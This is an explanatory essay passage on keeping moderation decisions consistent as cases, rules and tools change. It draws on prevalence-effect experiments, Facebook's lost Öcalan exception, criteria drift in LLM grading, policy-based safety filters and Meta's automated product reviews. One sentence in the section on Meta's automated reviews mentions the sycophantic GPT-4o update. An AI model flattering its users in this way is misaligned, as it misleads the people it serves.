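When a reviewer wins an appeal, the company should correct the answer for everyone who judged that message. If many reviewers appeal over the same clause, someone should rewrite it. Requiring extra approval before an appeal, as Cognizant did, reduces appeals without reducing mistakes. The company should not penalize reviewers for marking a reasonable number of messages "unsure" if they explain why.

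A score should cover more than a week before it affects anyone's pay or job. Over eight weeks and 440 audited decisions, a reviewer whose true rate is 98% would almost never fall below 95%. One whose true rate is 92% would reach 95% by luck about 1% of the time, compared with 17% in a single week. Managers shouldn't see named results from a trial of instructions, because reviewers who fear for their jobs will ask colleagues for the answers and spoil the comparison.

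A company should also watch whether difficult cases are piling up in the queue, which the score doesn't measure. If they are piling up while accuracy rises, reviewers are probably choosing the easy ones. On a release committee, members who know that the organiser likes to plant outdated version numbers will check every version number, and they may have less attention left for a fault that nobody has thought of planting. The organiser should change the kinds of fault from one file to the next, and praise a good question even when it turns out that nothing was wrong.

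## Keeping decisions consistent as cases, rules and tools change

A trial shows how reviewers decide while it is running. Afterwards, violations may become rarer, someone may edit the rule, or the company may replace its software. Any of these can unintentionally change reviewers' decisions.

### When violations become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Students who saw a steady mix didn't change how they judged the dots.

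In another of their experiments, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. This result is worrying because release committees do similar work.

In the dot experiments, people widened what they counted as blue even when researchers told them that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

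People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

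If violations become rare on a platform, one line of research predicts that reviewers will flag too much, and the other predicts that they will flag too little. Levari and Wolfe later jointly proposed that which error people make depends on whether they find out about their mistakes.

Anna, the hypothetical reviewer from the first section, catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of permitted messages. Suppose she keeps the same standard while violations become rarer.

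| Of 200 messages | Half are violations | One in ten is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages Anna flags | 100 | 46 |
| Violations she misses | 16 | 3 |
| Permitted messages she flags | 16 | 29 |

If nobody tells Anna which decisions were wrong, she can notice only that she flags less than half as many messages as before. She may suspect that she has become careless and start flagging more. If she learns that 29 of her 32 mistakes were false alarms, she will start flagging less.

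In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested this on 51 people, using the same kind of dots. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, the same people called fewer dots blue if they were told after each dot whether they were right, and more dots blue if they got no feedback. Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, so the shift was in their decision threshold. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback didn't widen the category when the feedback stopped.

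Nobody seems to have run this experiment on content reviewers, so it is hard to say which way a given team will drift. Reviewers often get lopsided feedback, because users appeal when a platform removes their posts, while few people complain about a violation they never saw. That should push reviewers towards missing violations. But unlike the people judging dots, reviewers have a written rule to check. Real targets can also be much rarer in practice than the 10% in the dot experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their share in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

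Drift towards flagging less can be right. If misses and false alarms do equal harm, reviewers should demand more evidence when violations are rare, which is why Ben got more decisions right than Anna in the first section. But the company should make that choice openly, rather than let standards shift because a team has seen few violations for a few months.

To check whether reviewers' threshold for flagging content is shifting, a company can mix borderline reference cases into ordinary work each month, keeping their difficulty constant. If reviewers flag 30% of the permitted cases in January and 45% in June, they are applying the rule more broadly. If they also catch fewer violations, the threshold is not the only problem, and they may be tired or confused about the rule.

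Correcting the drift is harder. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a recent attempt, describes the effect as particularly stubborn. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in an earlier study helped people find more rare targets. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted cases are therefore a good way to measure drift, but a second reader is probably a better safeguard for the most dangerous categories.

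### When the company loses part of a rule

Reviewers can also faithfully apply a rule that is incomplete because the company has lost part of it. The best documented case is *Öcalan’s isolation*, a July 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against content decisions by Meta, then called Facebook.

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which several governments list as a terrorist organisation. Öcalan has been in prison in Turkey since 1999. The user invited people to discuss ending his solitary confinement and didn't mention the PKK or endorse violence. Facebook had designated Öcalan as dangerous, and its rules forbade support for people with that designation. An automated system flagged the post, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator agreed.

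Both moderators were wrong under Facebook's rules. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan, the company had written an exception that let people discuss the conditions of a designated person's confinement. But Facebook failed to transfer the exception when it moved to a new review system in 2018, and had not shared it throughout its policy team. A copy remained in a training annex that moderators could technically open but would have struggled to find, and the reviewer in this case had no access to it.

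Facebook discovered the loss about three years later, while preparing to explain the removal to the Board. It restored the post within days, but by late June it still hadn't put the exception back into its moderators' guidance. When the Board asked how many other posts moderators had wrongly removed, Facebook said that finding out was "not technically feasible". It didn't collect error rates for individual rules or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance.

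Measuring agreement between reviewers would not have revealed this problem, because neither moderator knew the exception existed. The Board blamed secrecy for much of the delay. If Facebook had published the exception, users could have pointed it out whenever a moderator ignored it. Facebook feared that people would exploit detailed rules to spread harmful posts. That concern is fair for some rules, but it seems unlikely that anyone could have done much harm by exploiting this one.

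The Board also recommended that Facebook check its automated filters and remove training examples that came from the mistake. Meta agreed in August 2021 to restore the exception and train its reviewers, but declined to change the filters. It said that the filters learn from moderators' answers to a set of guiding questions, and that the exception had never been one of those questions.

This reply isn't fully convincing, because Meta also wrote that the additional guidance makes reviewers' decisions more accurate. A moderator who hadn't been given the exception would be more likely to answer that a post about Öcalan's prison conditions "supports" him, and that answer would then train the filter. The number of such posts may have been too small to matter, but Meta didn't make that argument.

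### Version numbers, owners and re-review

The company could have noticed or repaired the damage much earlier by taking a few routine precautions, each based on something that went wrong.

Facebook couldn't list the affected decisions. If every decision includes the version number of the rule and the clause the reviewer relied on, anyone can find the decisions made without a given exception. Such records would also have contained a warning. If reviewers cite an exception 50 times a month and then never cite it again after a software change, the exception has probably disappeared, since the cases themselves are unlikely to change so suddenly.

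An exception to a rule can get lost in a change of system if nobody checks for it. Each exception should therefore have an owner, a named person who confirms after every change that reviewers can still find it. The owner also keeps a test post that would break the rules without the exception. When the company switches systems, a few reviewers judge that post using only what the new system shows them. If they remove it, the company delays the switch.

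Restoring a lost exception helps future users but doesn't correct old mistakes, so the company also needs to review earlier decisions. To save work, it can review only the decisions that the change could overturn. These are removals when an exception is added or restored, and approvals when a prohibition is added.

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 posts removed under the affected clause. It re-reviews a random 400 and finds that 20 of them, or 5%, should have stayed up. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.3% to 7.6%, so between 330 and 760 of the 10,000 posts probably need restoring. The company could search all the removed posts for mentions of prisons or detention and have people read the matches. It should also take the wrong labels out of the filter's training data, whether or not it restores the posts.

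Planned changes need a clear starting date as well. Meta says it trains reviewers during the two weeks before it starts enforcing a new policy, with short videos for minor changes and classes for larger ones. Reviewers know both versions during this period, and some will apply the new one early. They should be able to see which version is in force from the version number on the screen.

### When reviewers revise the criteria as they work

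Reviewers sometimes change a rule themselves halfway through a batch. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants checked whether a model had correctly picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Each chose criteria, graded the model's answers as good or bad, and used a tool called EvalGen to turn the criteria into automatic checks.

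Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes "criteria drift".

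The study was small, participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and all of them were developers rather than trained reviewers. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's answers. A new model would produce different answers, which could lead people to change their criteria again.

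*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after they had seen the outputs. The researchers leave open whether this was genuine drift or whether people were fitting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. The difference matters a great deal for approvals, because a criterion fitted to one model's answers may be useless for the next model, or may let the first model's faults through.

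Suppose a reviewer is grading 100 answers from a health chatbot, and the criterion is that every answer must recommend seeing a doctor. After 60 answers she decides that this is silly for a paper cut, and that the criterion should apply only to serious symptoms. She is learning something if

- she can write the change down as a clause and explain how it serves the rule's purpose,
- she would defend it without knowing whether it raises or lowers the chatbot's score, and
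- she goes back and regrades the first 60 answers.

If a grader marks only the last 40 answers more leniently, the score depends on the order in which she read them. If she relaxes the criterion because the chatbot keeps failing it, she has lowered the standard. Changing the criterion from "all" to "most" proper nouns is reasonable if an occasional common noun does no harm, but not if someone is about to rely on the list.

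Refusing to change can also cause errors. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice gave an answer a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. It would have been better to correct the earlier grades, which might have left no wrong grades instead of two.

Companies can test whether a revised criterion works beyond the outputs someone has already seen by trying it on 50 new answers, ideally including some from a different model. Experts decide which answers are acceptable, and the reviewer then grades them under the old criterion and the new one. If the grades under the new criterion are closer to the experts' decisions, the revision is probably a real improvement. Companies should revise criteria on practice cases, before a test that counts begins.

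### Using a model to find gaps in a rule

In August 2023 OpenAI described a procedure for this revision that uses its AI model GPT-4. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the rule to label the same examples, without access to the experts' labels. The experts review the examples where the labels differ, ask the model to explain its choices, and clarify any ambiguous parts of the rule. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that the procedure could shorten the work from months to hours.

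The model is useful here partly because it has no record of the policy team's meetings. For example, the experts might allow a post about Öcalan's prison conditions that the model flags as support for a dangerous person. If the model's explanation cites the sentence that forbids support, the experts can see that the exception they had in mind isn't in the text. A new recruit might have found the same gap, but only after removing some real posts.

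When an expert and a model apply a rule differently, the rule may be unclear, the model may have misread a clear rule, or the expert may have relied on an unwritten criterion. If experts always change the text until the model's decisions match theirs, they will treat all three problems the same way and gradually add clauses that are useful only for that model. They should change the text only if a person could reasonably have read it as the model did.

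### Filters that take the written policy as input

Until recently, a company that changed its rule had to label new examples and retrain its filter. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. The company supplies its written policy with each message, and the model returns a verdict on whether the message breaks that policy, along with its reasoning. A change to the policy takes effect with the next message. Other developers offer similar filters.

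OpenAI acknowledged that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a policy-based reasoning model on complicated risks, and that the reasoning model takes more time and computing power. A platform might therefore use a fast conventional filter for most messages and the reasoning model for difficult cases or new rules.

The biggest advantage for maintenance is that mistakes don't stay hidden in training data. If a company using such a filter lost an exception, it could put the missing paragraph back in the policy and the filter would have it immediately. But exceptions are also easier to lose, because someone who tidies up the policy in effect releases a new filter and may not realize that it needs approval.

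The approval should therefore cover one version of the model together with one version of the policy. Before changing either, the company can run the old and new combinations on the same 1,000 cases and read every case where the verdict changes. Suppose an edit meant to allow news reports about drug smuggling changes 26 verdicts. Twenty are for news reports, as intended, but six are for drug advertisements that the filter now allows. The company should not install that edit, even though overall accuracy would hardly change.

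### Wording for models and wording for people

A company that uses one policy document for both its filter and its reviewers assumes that the same wording works for both. There seems to be no experiment that compares how people and models respond to the same set of alternative wordings, but the indirect evidence suggests some caution about this assumption.

Detailed guidelines helped the people tested by Röttger and colleagues, but a detailed specification didn't help the AI judge tested by Li and colleagues. These results show that a company can't assume wording tested on people will work for an AI judge, or the reverse. The studies used different tasks, so they can't show that people benefit from detail and models don't.

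In a study by Shankar and colleagues, all participants wanted a check that the model's answers contained no hashtags. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked for the "#" character. That suited one participant, who was happy for "#Nike" to appear as "Nike". Another wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether if it had appeared only as a hashtag, and the check didn't match that person's grades at all. Both had accepted the same sentence describing the check, and GPT-4 had to pick one reading of it. More grading could not fix this, because every version of the check that GPT-4 wrote used the same reading.

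People and programs also have different strengths. Participants found it hard to judge whether an answer was under a word limit, but a program can check this perfectly. It makes sense to keep one master rule with numbered clauses, which the reviewers' and filter's versions can explain differently. The company should then test both versions on the same reference cases. If an edit raises the filter's score but lowers the reviewers' score, the company can keep it in the filter's version only, as long as the clause still means the same thing.

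### Meta's automated product reviews

Automation also affects the people who approve products. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Previously, a feature generally needed approval from human reviewers before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

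Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. Former employees worried that product teams are under pressure to launch quickly and aren't privacy experts. In October 2025, press reports described job cuts in Meta's risk organisation as the company carried out its move from manual to more automated reviews.

Automating routine reviews makes sense in principle, because a person adds little by checking minor changes such as a button's colour, and a program applies the same questions every time. But Meta's reply depends on how well the system recognises low-risk changes, and the system relies on answers from the team that wants to launch. OpenAI, for example, expected the sycophantic update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and would presumably have described it that way in a questionnaire.

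The company could check this by having people review a random sample of the automatic launch approvals without seeing the system's decision. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if reviewers read 60 approvals and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad approvals could still be as high as 5%.

Automation also changes which cases people see. Reviewers who used to get a mix of trivial and serious features would now get mostly serious ones. In the experiment by Levari and colleagues, people narrowed their category when its members became more common. If reviewers behave similarly, a feature that would have worried them a year ago might look mild beside the rest of the queue. The same could happen to content reviewers once a filter removes the easy cases. This is speculation from an experiment with dots, but reference cases from before the change would reveal any such shift.

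### A maintenance schedule for one filter policy

The schedule below is for the biology filter on Model K, the fictional chatbot with the sign-off form. It assumes a team of 12 reviewers, and the numbers are only examples.

| When | What to do | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Mix 40 borderline reference cases into each reviewer's ordinary work | The share flagged has moved by more than 10 points since approval |
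| Every month | Count how often reviewers cite each clause | They have stopped citing a clause they used to need |
| Every three months | Have each exception's owner find it on the reviewers' screen and in the filter's policy | The exception is missing, or its owner has left |
| Every three months | Have someone judge 100 old decisions again without seeing the first verdict | The new verdicts differ mostly in one direction |
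| Every three months | Read a random sample of messages that the filter didn't flag | The filter may be catching less than 90% of violations |
| Before any change to the wording | Assign a new version number and compare both versions on the same 1,000 cases | Any verdict changes that nobody intended |
| After a change to the wording | Review the earlier decisions that it could overturn, and correct the labels | The sample contains wrong decisions |
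| Before any change to the model, the screen or the review software | Run the test case for every exception | Any test case fails |
| After six months, or sooner if the filter or rule changes | Repeat the full test and ask the approver to sign again | The filter fails either limit on the form |

At 45 seconds per case, the monthly reference cases would take the whole team six hours. A company that can't spare the time should start with the test cases for exceptions, which take a few minutes to run whenever the software changes. One such test would probably have prevented three years of wrong removals at Facebook.
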